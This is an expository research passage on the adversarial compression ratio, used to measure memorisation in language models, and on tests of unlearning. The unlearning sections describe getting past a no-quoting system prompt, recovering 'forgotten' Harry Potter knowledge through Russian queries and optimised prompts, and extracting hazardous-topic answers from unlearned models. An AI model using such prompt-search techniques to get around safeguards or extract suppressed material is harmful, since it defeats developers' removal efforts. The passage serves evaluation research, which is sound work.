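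Here $\kappa(t)$ measures the compute used for $t$ tokens of reasoning. The minimum selects the best stopping point, and Pass is the median over many random runs. Suppose a text takes 40 bits to encode with no reasoning and 5 bits after 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and that $\kappa$ is the number of reasoning tokens, or 1 if there are none. The reasoning adds $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits, for a total of 15. A prompt that reduced the text to 5 bits with no reasoning would therefore save 10 bits, and reproducing the text without that prompt would typically take $2^{10}$ times as many tokens, counting repeated attempts.

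## Which texts turn out to be compressible?

Famous quotations are often compressible and recent news sentences apparently aren't, while ordinary sentences from the training data fall in between. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that Schwarzschild and colleagues ran in 2024 on Pythia, a family of models from 2023. These models are small and old, but their training data, the Pile, is public, so anyone can check whether a text was in it.

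### Four kinds of text

Nobody has a list of the texts a model has memorised, so nobody can calculate how often the ACR is right. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead chose kinds of text where they mostly knew what a sensible measure should find. They ran MiniPrompt on each text and counted it as memorised if its ACR was above 1. The table gives the results for the language model Pythia-1.4B.

| Kind of text | In the training data? | Share compressible |
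|---|---|---|
| Random strings of tokens | no | none |
| Associated Press sentences from November 2023 | no | none |
| Sentences from Wikipedia articles | yes | some |
| Famous quotations | yes | 47% |

The 100 random strings were 3 to 17 tokens long and read as gibberish. The 100 quotations had an average ratio of 1.17, but 53 of them weren't compressible at all. If those 53 had an average ratio of 0.6, for example, the other 47 averaged about 1.8.

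The average for Wikipedia sentences was between those for quotations and news. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that the compressible ones appear many times on the internet, and give the example "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." This sentence follows a formula that would suit almost any old building, so a prompt might only have to supply the name, the type of building and the city. The model could then fill in the rest from the formula without having memorised this particular sentence. Running the same search on a sentence with the same wording about a building that isn't in the Pile could test this.

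The smaller Pythia-410M showed a similar pattern across the four kinds of text, as did Pythia-1.4B when random search replaced GCG.

The 47% figure could be too low or too high. MiniPrompt can miss short prompts, so some of the other 53 quotations may be compressible too. But some of the 47 could be false successes like those Cooper and colleagues found in their own runs, and nobody appears to have published a recheck.

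### How much the controls show

The random strings were almost certain to be incompressible. Pythia's vocabulary has just over 50,000 tokens, so by the counting argument, fewer than 1 in 50,000 random strings can have a prompt shorter than themselves. Among 100 strings, the expected number with a shorter prompt is below 0.002.

The result rules out a gross error in the software, such as accepting prompts at random, but not the false successes that Cooper and colleagues found. Those come from prompts that very nearly work, and a random string is unlikely to have even a nearly working prompt shorter than itself.

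The news sentences are a much better test because the counting argument doesn't settle the result in advance. An ordinary sentence contains so little information that a shorter prompt could in principle single it out. If Pythia were easy to steer into producing any fluent sentence, a short prompt would not be evidence of memorisation, but the search found no prompts shorter than the news sentences.

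If this control used 100 news sentences, finding no compressible ones is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. Some of the difference between 0% and 47% could also be due to style rather than to whether Pythia had seen the text. News stories are full of names, dates and figures that a model can't predict, while quotations tend to use common words.

The age of the training data may have made the news sentences even harder to compress. The Pile dates from 2020, about three years before the sentences were written, although Schwarzschild and colleagues say that the training set includes news articles from just a few months before. Sentences from late 2023 are likely to mention people and events that were not in the news when the Pile was assembled.

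In another comparison, which controls for some of these differences, Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the 100 quotations and measured the paraphrases on Pythia-1.4B. The average ratio fell from 1.17 to 0.68, and the compressible share fell from 47% to 11%. The 95% confidence intervals for these shares are about 37% to 57% for the originals and 6% to 19% for the paraphrases, so the drop is too large to be chance. Most of the quotations' compressibility therefore depends on their exact wording, as expected if the model had memorised them.

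The 11% rate for paraphrases is well above the rate for news. Some paraphrases may have kept long stretches of the original, or short, general sentences may be easier to produce than news sentences, even if the model has never seen them. If the second explanation accounted for all eleven, a similar number of the original quotations, roughly a quarter of the 47, might have been compressible without any memorisation. To tell which explanation is right, one would have to check how much of the original wording the eleven paraphrases share.

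A text can be compressible even if the model has never seen it. Cooper and colleagues later found a prompt one token shorter than a quotation that postdates Llama 2 13B's training.

### Larger models compress more quotations

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested the quotations on four Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. Both the average ratio and the share of compressible quotations were higher in the larger models. Larger models also reproduce more of their training data in completion tests.

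Larger models might also be easier to steer with odd prompts. Running the news sentences on the 12-billion-parameter model would test this, but results for all four kinds of text have been published only for the two smallest models. An easier search is unlikely to explain the trend, because when Skapars and colleagues tried to recover random prompts, larger models were about as hard to search as smaller ones from the same family, or harder.

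Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, provide much broader evidence on size, though from a completion test. They gave 20 models from six families 32 tokens of training text and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 32 exactly. Larger models generally completed more samples than smaller ones in the same family, but the differences between families were much greater, up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, which is trained only on code, completed nearly 10% of its samples, while the first generation of OLMo had the lowest rate. Size is therefore a useful guide to memorization only when the training data are the same.

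Their results also suggest that famous quotations may not be the most compressible kind of text. They classed about three quarters of the samples memorised by the Pythia models as structural text, such as code and mathematical expressions. Free prose made up 5.5% of the memorised samples in the 1-billion-parameter model and 8.6% in the 12-billion-parameter model. These shares depend on which parts of the training data they sampled. Even so, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested no code, so their four categories leave out a kind of text that models often reproduce exactly.

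### Where should the threshold be?

The figures of 47% and 11% depend on the rule that a text counts as memorised when its ratio is above 1. Schwarzschild and colleagues' definition is more general. A training text $y$ is memorised if

$$\mathrm{ACR}(M, y) > \tau(y)$$

where the threshold $\tau(y)$ can be different for each text. They used 1 for their main results, and they say that their aim isn't to argue for a particular threshold.

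One alternative is to compare the model with an ordinary compression program, which can't have memorised the text. Programs such as gzip look for repetition within a file and do badly on single sentences. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore used SMAZ, a program for short strings that replaces common English fragments with short codes from a built-in table. If SMAZ halves the length of a sentence, the threshold for that sentence is 2. At that threshold, a quotation with a ratio of 1.5 no longer counts as memorised, but Hamlet's line, with a ratio of 3, still does. Across their four kinds of text, this rule labelled far fewer texts as memorised than a threshold of 1 did.

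The SMAZ rule is stricter than it looks, because SMAZ's ratio compares bytes and the ACR compares tokens. Hamlet's line has 41 characters, or 41 bytes. If SMAZ halves that, the result is about 20 bytes. A token number from a vocabulary of 50,000 fits into two bytes, so a ten-token prompt also takes up 20 bytes. But with a threshold of 2, the twelve-token line passes only if its prompt has five tokens or fewer. A prompt of six to ten tokens would fail even though it takes up no more space than the SMAZ version.

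Schwarzschild and colleagues also suggest setting the threshold with a second language model known not to have been trained on the text. With arithmetic coding, that model could store the illustrative 23-token sentence from earlier in about 92 bits. At 16 bits per token, the uncompressed sentence takes 368 bits, so the threshold would be 4, and only a prompt of five tokens or fewer would count as evidence of memorisation. This rule is demanding because the prompt has to be more compact than the best encoding available from a model trained on the language but not on the text.

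Such a rule could also help with texts that are easy to generate from a description. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention the prompt "count from 1 to 1000", which makes a chat model write out the list. If every number and comma is one token, the list has about 2,000 tokens, so the ratio is in the hundreds, even though the model can generate the list without having stored it. They consider such cases a grey area outside the scope of their paper, which is mainly about creative works. The list would also be highly predictable to a second language model, which would raise the threshold for it.

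Schwarzschild and colleagues think regulators and litigators can adjust the threshold for legal use. A higher ratio is more persuasive evidence of memorisation, but no particular value separates memorised texts from the rest.

### Telling a model not to quote

If a developer tries to remove a text from a model, testers can measure the ACR before and after. The simplest attempt only adds an instruction, like the one against famous quotes that Schwarzschild and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat. As the earlier example showed, a new search can get around the instruction.

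They repeated this with five quotations, all of which were compressible both with and without the instruction. The paper gives average ratios of 6.54 and 4.74 "with versus without the unlearning system prompt, respectively", which would mean the quotations were more compressible when the model had been told not to give them. But the next sentence says that the instruction seems to make compression slightly harder, so the two numbers are probably in the wrong order.

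Both averages are far above the 1.17 for Pythia, but the two experiments aren't comparable. Every Llama prompt contained the request "Give me a famous quote.", and the count seems to include only the tokens that the search added. Suppose the quotation about imperfection has 24 tokens and the request has six. If the search added two tokens, the ratio is 12, but counting the request as well lowers it to 3.

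This case is a useful test because the instruction doesn't change the model's weights. Whatever the model had stored about the quotations is still there, and a good measure should still detect it. The ACR does, whereas a completion test would suggest that the quotations were gone. But the average ratio still fell by more than a quarter, so if another form of unlearning reduces a ratio from 6.5 to 4.7, that drop alone is not evidence that the model has forgotten anything.

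### Unlearning invented authors

The second case does change the weights. TOFU, a benchmark built by the same five researchers, contains 200 profiles of invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn these answers only from TOFU. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the small model Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 question-answer pairs and then tried to make it forget 5% of them. They used gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the loss on the chosen texts, whereas ordinary training reduces it.

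After 16 steps, little more than one pass through the 200 pairs, the model couldn't complete any of the answers exactly. It could still answer fluently, though. After 20 steps, when asked what the parents of an author called Hina Ameen did for a living, it said her father was an environmental scientist and her mother an architect. The correct answer was an estate agent and a doctor. A considerable part of the supposedly forgotten material was still compressible when exact completion had fallen to zero.

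It makes sense that completion fails first, because the output is wrong as soon as one correct token becomes only the second most likely, while a search can try other prompts.

The remaining compressibility may not come from the model retaining the forgotten answers, however. TOFU's answers resemble one another, and the model's wrong answer about Hina Ameen's parents has the same sentence structure as the right one, so a prompt might only need to supply the two professions. To separate the two explanations, one would have to train Phi-1.5 on only the other 95% of the data and measure how compressible the missing answers are for that model.

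*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that such patterns exist. Schwarzschild and two other creators of TOFU worked on the paper. The researchers turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy also improved on questions about other invented authors, who were absent from its training. The model could not have learned the facts about them, so it must have picked up some regularity in the questions or answers. Compressibility after unlearning could partly reflect such regularities.

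### Trying to forget Harry Potter

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich trained Llama-2-chat to forget the Harry Potter books and reported that it no longer seemed to know them. Schwarzschild and colleagues found several signs that the information was still in the model. When they asked in Russian who Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape were, it answered correctly. Its loss on correct answers had risen, but overall was still clearly lower than its loss on wrong ones.

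They then searched for prompts that would make the model begin its reply affirmatively, without using any information about the correct answer. With these prompts, the original model answered 57% of the questions correctly, and the model that was supposed to have forgotten the books answered 50% correctly. If there were about 100 questions, this difference could be due to chance.

The figures of 57% and 50% measure how often the model could be made to answer correctly, not how many texts were compressible. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the ACR separately and found that nearly the same share of Harry Potter texts was compressible before and after unlearning. In one example, a prompt made up of "Harry Potter quoted", a hyphen and "brave theme" produced the exact text of Dumbledore's line that begins "It is our choices, Harry".

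This is good evidence that the training had mostly taught the model to avoid the subject. It is weaker evidence about the books themselves, because people quote Dumbledore's line all over the internet, and the model could have learned it from those quotations rather than from the novel.

### Later tests of unlearning

Russinovich later helped develop a method that does bring the ratio down. In *Obliviate*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) try to stop a model from reproducing a text word for word while keeping its knowledge of what the text is about. They select tokens at regular intervals, for example one after every five. At these positions, they train the model to remove the correct token from its ten most likely candidates and share out the probability among the other nine. Elsewhere, they train it to keep its original probabilities.

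Russinovich and Salem measured the ACR of the first five sentences of Harry Potter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-2.5-7B. After the treatment, the ratios were below 1. Rephrased versions of the sentences, which the models had never seen, had about the same ratios as the originals did after the treatment. This suggests that the treatment made the sentences about as hard to produce as new text on the same subject, although five sentences is a very small sample.

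The two Harry Potter studies are consistent. The 2023 training made the model avoid the subject, and a good prompt could get around that. The newer method interferes with the exact sequence of words that a prompt must reproduce under the ACR. It deliberately leaves the content in place, and Russinovich and Salem warn that a determined user could still extract information through a series of yes-or-no questions. A ratio below 1 may be enough for a publisher who objects to verbatim copying, but it does little for a person who wants private facts removed.

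A low ratio also can't show that a developer never trained a model on a text. Russinovich and Salem point out that methods of proving what a model was trained on often rely on verbatim reproduction, which a developer can suppress after training.

The result of an audit can also depend on how one asks the question. Feng and colleagues applied a version of the ACR to Zephyr-7B and to two copies of it that had undergone different kinds of unlearning, called RMU and NPO. The material was a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security. For each question, they searched for the shortest addition to the prompt that produced the correct answer, and counted a success if it was shorter than a set limit. They defined a correct answer in three ways:

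| What the model had to do | Effect of unlearning on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Rank the correct letter above the other three | small reduction with both methods |
| Rank the correct letter above every other token in the vocabulary | large reduction with both methods |
| Write out the text of the correct answer | reduction with RMU on two of the three subjects, tendency to increase with NPO |

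Only the last of these resembles the original ACR, because a single letter can't be compressed. In that version, one of the unlearned models produced the correct answers more readily than the original model did. NPO more plausibly changed how the model responds to unusual prompts, much as the instruction not to quote changed the ratios in Llama 2. It is unlikely to have taught the model the answers.

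Feng and colleagues nevertheless recommend memorisation tests like the ACR for checking unlearning. They say that unlearning has failed if the text still counts as memorised, but that the result is inconclusive if it doesn't. A negative result is clearly inconclusive, since the search may have missed a short prompt, or the information may survive in other words. But a positive result shows that unlearning has failed only if the test doesn't also count unseen texts as memorised, which it sometimes does with a threshold of 1. A comparison with a model that was never trained on the text would make a positive result much stronger evidence.

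Feng and colleagues also favour tests that add as little information as possible. In an earlier study of unlearning, other researchers optimised 100-token prompts and reached nearly 55% accuracy on a test of about 1,300 four-choice questions. Feng and colleagues estimate that storing that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits and that 100 tokens can hold about 1,500, so the prompt could in principle have contained the answers itself. A five-token prompt can hold only about 75 bits, so when the ACR is high, the prompt has much less room to contain the text. When the ACR is just above 1, the prompt is nearly as long as the text, so the ratio gives only weak protection against this problem.

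### Newer models

There appear to be no published ACR measurements for any major model released in 2025 or 2026. The newest models with published ratios are Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024. Even in 2026, Cooper and colleagues measured Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model.

Some recent papers use related measures that are easy to mistake for the ACR. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) tests unlearning on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B with a fixed number of optimised prompt tokens, and counts how many output tokens match the training text. The number is fixed because, according to the paper, trying different prompt lengths takes too much computing on large datasets. The count can't be converted into an ACR because the method doesn't search for the shortest prompt.

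Chen and colleagues report a "compression ratio" for models including OLMo 3 (2025), and cite the ACR paper for it. However, they take a training text that the model can continue exactly after 32 tokens of context, and find the smallest part of that context that still produces the same continuation, instead of searching for a prompt. Their ratio is the length of this part divided by 32, so a lower number means stronger memorisation, the reverse of the ACR.

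Their ratio does imply a minimum for the ACR. If a fraction $r$ of the context is enough to produce the next 32 tokens, then a prompt of $32r$ tokens works, and the minimal prompt can't be longer than that:

$$\mathrm{ACR} \ge \frac{32}{32r} = \frac{1}{r}$$

In the Pythia and StarCoder models, $r$ was often 0.5 or less, which means an ACR of at least 2. On OLMo 3, likewise, a continuation has an ACR above 1 whenever part of the context is enough to produce it, and an optimised prompt might raise the ACR further. These results are the closest thing to an ACR measurement for a model from 2025. But they cover only texts that had already passed a completion test, so they don't show how many famous quotations or Wikipedia sentences are compressible on OLMo 3.

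One also cannot extrapolate from Pythia to today's leading models. They are much larger, which tends to increase memorisation, but their training data and methods also differ. In completion tests, Chen and colleagues found a lower memorisation rate in OLMo 3 than in OLMo 2 models of the same size, and they attribute the difference to OLMo 3's larger training set.

The missing measurements wouldn't require much equipment. The smaller OLMo 3 model has 7 billion parameters, a size that Schwarzschild and colleagues could handle with four workstation graphics cards. Its training data are public, so researchers could test quotations that appear in the data and similar ones that don't.

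## Does a short prompt prove that the model has stored the text?

Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that if a model can produce a phrase from its training data using a prompt with fewer tokens than the phrase, the phrase "must be stored somehow within the weights". Under greedy decoding, the output depends only on the prompt and the weights. When a four-token prompt produces the twelve tokens of Hamlet's line, the prompt is too short to contain the line, so they reason that the rest must come from the weights.

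The weights contribute to every output, but not always by storing a copy of the text. They also encode grammar, spelling, stock phrases and facts, which help the model produce sentences that were not in its training data. For example, given "worst", "possible" and "scenario", a model trained on English can add "the" and put the words in a sensible order.

Token counts are also a poor measure of information. By the earlier estimate, seven freely chosen tokens can carry all the information in an ordinary 23-token sentence, so a 22-token prompt can carry about three times as much information as the sentence contains. Schwarzschild and colleagues considered measuring information instead, but chose token counts because they are easier to explain to people without technical training.

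The argument therefore fails as a proof, but it could still work as a rule of thumb if models can rarely compress a text they haven't memorised. Consistent with this, the search on Pythia found no prompts shorter than the news sentences.

### Rules instead of copies

A high ratio doesn't require a stored copy. The clearest example is the earlier prompt "count from 1 to 1000", because a model that has learned to count can generate the list from a rule. One could check this by asking for the numbers from 48,217 to 49,216, a list that probably appears in no document. The prompt would be about as short and the ratio about as high.

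Schwarzschild and colleagues leave such prompts aside, but their definition doesn't exclude them. It covers any text from the training data, and the numbers from 1 to 1,000 almost certainly appear there.

Repetitive text causes the same difficulty. The 2020 study that extracted training data from GPT-2 found many false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 and "I love you" repeated many times. It filtered these out by keeping only samples that were much more likely under GPT-2 than expected from a smaller model or a file compressor. Cooper and colleagues informally tested Llama 3.1 70B on two strings, one repeating "I love you" and the other the nonsense phrase "green pizza telescope". The model gave both a high probability, although it is unlikely to have seen the second in training.

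These cases involve lists rather than quotations, so they don't show that a model could compress a new sentence without having memorised it. Cooper and colleagues tested directly whether a model could do this.

### A remark made after training

They ran the compression search on Llama 2 13B with two quotations from athletes. One was Wayne Gretzky's line about missing the shots you don't take, which people had been quoting long before the model existed. The other was a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson during the 2026 NBA Finals, after his team came back from 29 points down. He said you may think about the worst possible scenario, but then have to do something about it.

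| | Gretzky's line | Brunson's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Made before the training cutoff? | yes | no |
| Tokens in the target | 17 | 23 |
| Tokens in the shortest prompt found | 14 | 22 |
| ACR | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| Words of the target in the prompt | none | ten |

Both ratios are above 1, so both texts are compressible by this test. Cooper and colleagues argue that a ratio above 1 isn't enough to show that the model memorised Gretzky's line, but they don't claim that it failed to do so.

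Brunson's remark is consistent with the definition, which applies only to training data, but it contradicts a claim by Schwarzschild and colleagues. In their experiments with Pythia, they never saw a text from outside the training data compress, and they took this as a sign that their method was robust against false positives. Cooper and colleagues point out that Schwarzschild's team ran these checks only on Pythia and had no such controls in its unlearning experiments, which used Llama-2-7B-chat and Phi-1.5.

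Several things weaken this result. Cooper and colleagues relaxed the success criterion, so a prompt can meet it without producing the target under greedy decoding. If the original criterion required a prompt just one token longer, the remark's ratio would be exactly 1 and it would no longer count as compressible. They mention running the search on other quotations from after the cutoff but give a ratio only for this one, so we can't tell how often new remarks are compressible. By their own standard, a recent date also doesn't prove that a text is new to the model, because someone may have said nearly the same thing before. Brunson's advice is general enough for that to be possible.

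However, the rule under test requires no minimum margin, so a ratio of 1.05 counts as much as a ratio of 3. The margin for Gretzky's line was only three tokens. A better search could also have found a larger margin for Brunson's remark.

### Charging for reused words

The Brunson prompt is a jumble of fragments that includes "allowed", "worst", "think", "THEN", "go", "do" and "possible scenario". It contains ten of the target's words, if "THEN" is counted despite its capitals. The target's other thirteen tokens are mostly punctuation and small words such as "to", "the" and "but". The model had to add those and put everything in order, the kind of task that general knowledge of English makes possible.

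The procedure allows a prompt to copy parts of the target, as the prompt for Hamlet's line does with "TOBE". Copying alone can't raise the ratio above 1. But if the prompt copies most of the target, the model has to fill in only a few easy words for the text to count as compressible.

Cooper and colleagues suggest charging extra for each reused word:

$$\mathrm{ACR}_\lambda = \frac{|y|}{|x^*| + \lambda o}$$

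Here $o$ is the number of target tokens that appear in the prompt, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. With $\lambda = 0$, this is the original ratio. If $o$ is 10 for Brunson's remark, any $\lambda$ above 0.1 brings its ratio below 1. The prompt for Gretzky's line shares no words with the target, so its ratio stays at 1.21 for any $\lambda$. The prompt for Hamlet's line reuses two words, so $\lambda = 1$ lowers its ratio from 3 to 2, and the line remains compressible.

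They offer the formula as an observation and haven't tested it. One problem is that it applies the penalty for reused words only after finding the shortest prompt. Suppose a 20-token target has an eight-token prompt with six reused words and a ten-token prompt with none. With a penalty of 1 per reused word, the formula uses the eight-token prompt and gives 20/14, or 1.43, although the ten-token prompt would give 2. Choosing the prompt that minimises $|x| + \lambda o$ would avoid this.

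A harder problem is that a prompt can hint at a word without containing it. "Permitted" hints at "allowed", and so does the Spanish word for "allowed". A penalty on exact copies would favour such substitutes. The penalty also applies to some of the best evidence of memorisation. If two opening words are enough to make a model recite a long speech, the model has very probably memorised it, but the formula counts those two words double when $\lambda$ is 1. Finally, the only obvious way to choose $\lambda$ is to measure how much reused words help with texts that the model can't have memorised.

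### Why the comparison text matters

The more general solution is to run the same procedure on matched controls, which are texts that were absent from the training data but otherwise resemble the text under test. If reused words, an effective search or plain predictability raises the compression ratio for suspected texts, it should raise the ratio for the controls as well.

In one experiment, Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with public training data, to repeat 50-token passages. The passages were the beginnings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. The model exactly repeated 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the new ones. It was copying from the prompt in both cases, though testing only the training passages might have made this look like a lot of memorisation.

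No one would seriously use that procedure to look for memorisation, but the ordinary completion test has a milder version of the same problem. Cooper and colleagues gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and of 5,000 entries from the year after its cutoff. They checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 tokens exactly, and then the next 50:

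| Length of the ending | Training text reproduced | Rate for non-training text | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

For ten-token endings, the model reproduced non-training text about 24% as often as training text. This suggests that counting every match as memorisation would overstate the number of memorised passages by about a third, though it doesn't show which passages the model had memorised. For 50-token endings, the model reproduced only one non-training passage, which turned out to contain older text.

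Most of the quotations in the ACR experiments are short, so they may be subject to the same error. The 24% figure doesn't apply to the ACR, because the completion test uses natural lead-ins and the ACR uses prompts found by a search. An optimised prompt can be fitted to any target, including a new one, so the share of false positives could be higher. Requiring the prompt to be shorter than the target tends to lower that share.

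### From controls to a threshold

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a conformal test, a standard statistical method that ranks a new item among known ones. For the ACR, one would measure the ratio of the suspected text and of $N$ matched controls, and then calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls with a ratio at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

If the suspected text were also new to the model, and the tester had chosen it in the same way as the controls, its ratio would be equally likely to take any of the $N + 1$ places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top 5% would be at most 5%. A tester who claims memorisation only when $\hat p$ is 0.05 or less therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the ratios.

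With Brunson's remark as the only control, Gretzky's line gets $\hat p = (1 + 0)/(1 + 1) = 0.5$. Gretzky's line has the higher ratio, but a new text would too half the time by chance. Certifying a 5% rate takes at least 19 controls, and with exactly 19, the suspected text needs a higher ratio than all of them.

With 99 controls, the suspected text's ratio has to exceed the fifth-largest control ratio. Suppose the suspected text and all the controls have 23 tokens, and the shortest prompts found for the six most compressible controls have 18, 20, 21, 22, 22 and 23 tokens. The fifth-largest control ratio is then 23/22, or 1.05. If the shortest prompt found for the suspected text has 21 tokens, three controls have ratios at least as high, so $\hat p$ is 0.04 and the text passes. If that prompt has 22 tokens, five controls do, so $\hat p$ is 0.06 and the text fails.

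Only three controls have a strictly higher ratio than the second text, but it fails because the test counts ties against it. If ties were broken at random, the text would rank fourth, fifth or sixth and pass two times out of three. Counting ties against the text keeps the false-positive rate below the stated level but misses some memorised texts. Ties would be common with the ACR, since a 23-token text can have only a few ratios near 1. A tester could reduce the number of ties by using the probability of the target to rank texts with equally short prompts, if this rule was set before the searches began.

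The threshold depends on the controls and doesn't have to be near 1. If Llama 2 13B turned out to compress many new remarks, the threshold might be 1.3, and Gretzky's line would not count as memorised. If new remarks were as hard to compress as the news sentences were for Pythia, the threshold might be 0.8, and a quotation with a ratio of 0.9 would count as memorised although its prompt is longer than the text. The threshold can vary widely even within one experiment. When Cooper and colleagues scored the Wikipedia endings by probability, keeping the false-positive rate to 0.1% required a probability above 0.95 for ten-token endings but only above about 0.000009 for 50-token endings.

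### What the guarantee leaves open

The 5% false-positive rate is an average over possible sets of controls. If there were no ties, 95% of sets of 99 controls would give a threshold whose actual false-positive rate is between about 1.7% and 10%. With 19 controls, the range would be about 0.1% to 18%, which is a good reason to use more than the minimum of 19.

The 5% false-positive rate also applies to only one text at a time. Someone who tests 100 new passages should expect up to five false claims. To keep the chance of even one false claim below 5% across ten passages, a simple correction lowers the allowed rate to 0.5% per passage, which requires at least 199 controls.

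A text that fails the test may still be memorised, since the search might have missed a short prompt. Missed prompts don't invalidate the guarantee as long as the search is run the same way on the suspected text and the controls, with no extra steps or random starts for the suspected text.

Choosing the controls is probably the hardest part. They should match the suspected text in source, style and length. Length matters because longer targets can reach higher compression ratios, as Schwarzschild and colleagues found. For a famous quotation, the natural controls are remarks of the same length made after the model's training cutoff. But the quotation may have become famous partly because it is simple and easy to continue, unlike an average press-conference remark. If the controls are harder to compress than a truly comparable line, the threshold will be too low and the false-positive rate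 higher than intended.

Some texts have no close match. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so he will write no new ones to compare them with. We can still compare them with recent mysteries by other writers, but the result then supports only the weaker claim that the text is easier to produce than recent mysteries in general.

Controls that the model has already seen cause the opposite error. They raise the threshold, so the test can miss text the model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues found twelve such passages among their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. Removing them raised the estimated rate of memorised 50-token endings from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest level the test allowed. With 99 controls, a few old sayings among the supposedly new remarks could hide a real case of memorisation.

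### The cost of 99 more searches

The test would also make the ACR much slower to compute. Most controls should be hard to compress, so at the worst-case speed given earlier, 99 of them would take about six weeks on one workstation graphics card.

Much of that time would go into finding the exact length of prompts that are far longer than the text. If each search takes about as many steps as the one for the "power of light" passage, limiting prompts to 26 tokens would cut the total to around twelve days. The searches are independent, so they can run in parallel, and the same controls can be reused for every suspected text of the same kind on the same model. This makes the test practical for a dispute over one book, but a general survey would need new controls for each new kind of text and each new model.

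### What other definitions would conclude

Other researchers have tried to separate memorisation from predictability by changing the definition instead.

**Extractable memorisation**, as Nasr and colleagues defined it in 2023, requires only that someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce a training text. A request to repeat the text satisfies this, so a capable model would count as having memorised nearly everything it can copy. Gretzky's line and the numbers from 1 to 1,000 would both qualify, and Brunson's remark would be excluded only because it wasn't in the training data. The ACR's length limit was meant to stop such copying from counting as memorisation.

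Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter version with two requirements. The text's score must exceed a threshold set by matched controls, and the model must be almost certain to produce the text within a realistic number of attempts. Text can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. When they prompted Llama 3.1 70B with text from *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the book met the first requirement, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A short optimised prompt that works is good evidence for the second requirement, because it makes the model produce the text on demand, but it doesn't establish the first.

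**Counterfactual memorisation**, due to Zhang and colleagues, compares models trained with and without a text $y$:

$$\mathrm{mem}(y) = \mathbb{E}[\text{score on } y \text{ after training with } y] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score on } y \text{ after training without } y]$$

This measure comes closest to what people usually mean by memorisation. The list of numbers should score near zero, because a model can learn to count from other lists. So should any sentence that a model can work out from general knowledge of English. Gretzky's line would probably score high, but only if every copy were removed from the training data. Removing one web page would leave thousands of other copies, so the score for that page would be close to zero.

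Retraining takes a lot of compute. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) trained 50 extra models to score 50 short passages this way, using a version of GPT-2 with just 124 million parameters. Repeating that for Llama 2 13B, which is about 100 times larger, would take more compute than most researchers have. Matched controls need much less because they keep the model fixed and change the text.

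Tiwari and colleagues propose a less expensive substitute that corrects for how common a text is. It divides the probability of a passage's ending $s$ after its own beginning $p$ by the average probability of the same ending after thousands of unrelated beginnings:

$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)}$$

A passage counts as memorised only if $P(s \mid p)$ and this ratio are both high enough. Completing "special prosecutor" with "Leon Jaworski", a Watergate prosecutor, gets a ratio of only 3. The highest-scoring example in their paper, a line of data about a "South Atlantic Sea Zone", gets 4,052. On the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that a simple probability threshold would label as memorised failed the new test. The share depends on a cutoff they set using easily predicted phrases, and they say this cutoff doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate.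 On the 50 passages for which they had retrained models, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation.

Tiwari and colleagues doubt that the ACR can separate common texts from memorised ones. They restrict their own correction to natural beginnings and don't study prompt search. If it were applied to an optimised prompt, it wouldn't have ruled out Brunson's remark. Under the relaxed criterion, the prompt gives the remark a probability of at least 0.09. If the remark contains about 92 bits of information, like the illustrative sentence of the same length, its probability without the prompt is about $2 \times 10^{-28}$. The ratio of the two probabilities is then more than $10^{26}$. It is this high because the remark isn't a common phrase and the search fitted the prompt to it.

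**Counting prompts** is the approach of Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*. They expect a memorised text to be reachable from many different prompts and a new one from few or none. Before searching, they calculate a score $\eta$ from how confidently and accurately the model continues the text from each possible starting point, giving more weight to short lead-ins. A text of $|s|$ tokens then counts as memorised if a search finds at least

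$$\lceil \eta \times |s| \rceil$$

sufficiently different prompts. With a score of 0.4, a 23-token text needs ten prompts. They report that their searches consistently succeeded for memorised texts and almost never for others.

One prompt for Brunson's remark would usually be too few under this rule. But the required number of prompts rises with $\eta$, so the test is easier for a text that shows very little sign of memorisation. For a 23-token text, a single prompt is enough if $\eta$ is above zero but no more than 1/23, or about 0.04. Requiring at least several prompts for every text would fix this.

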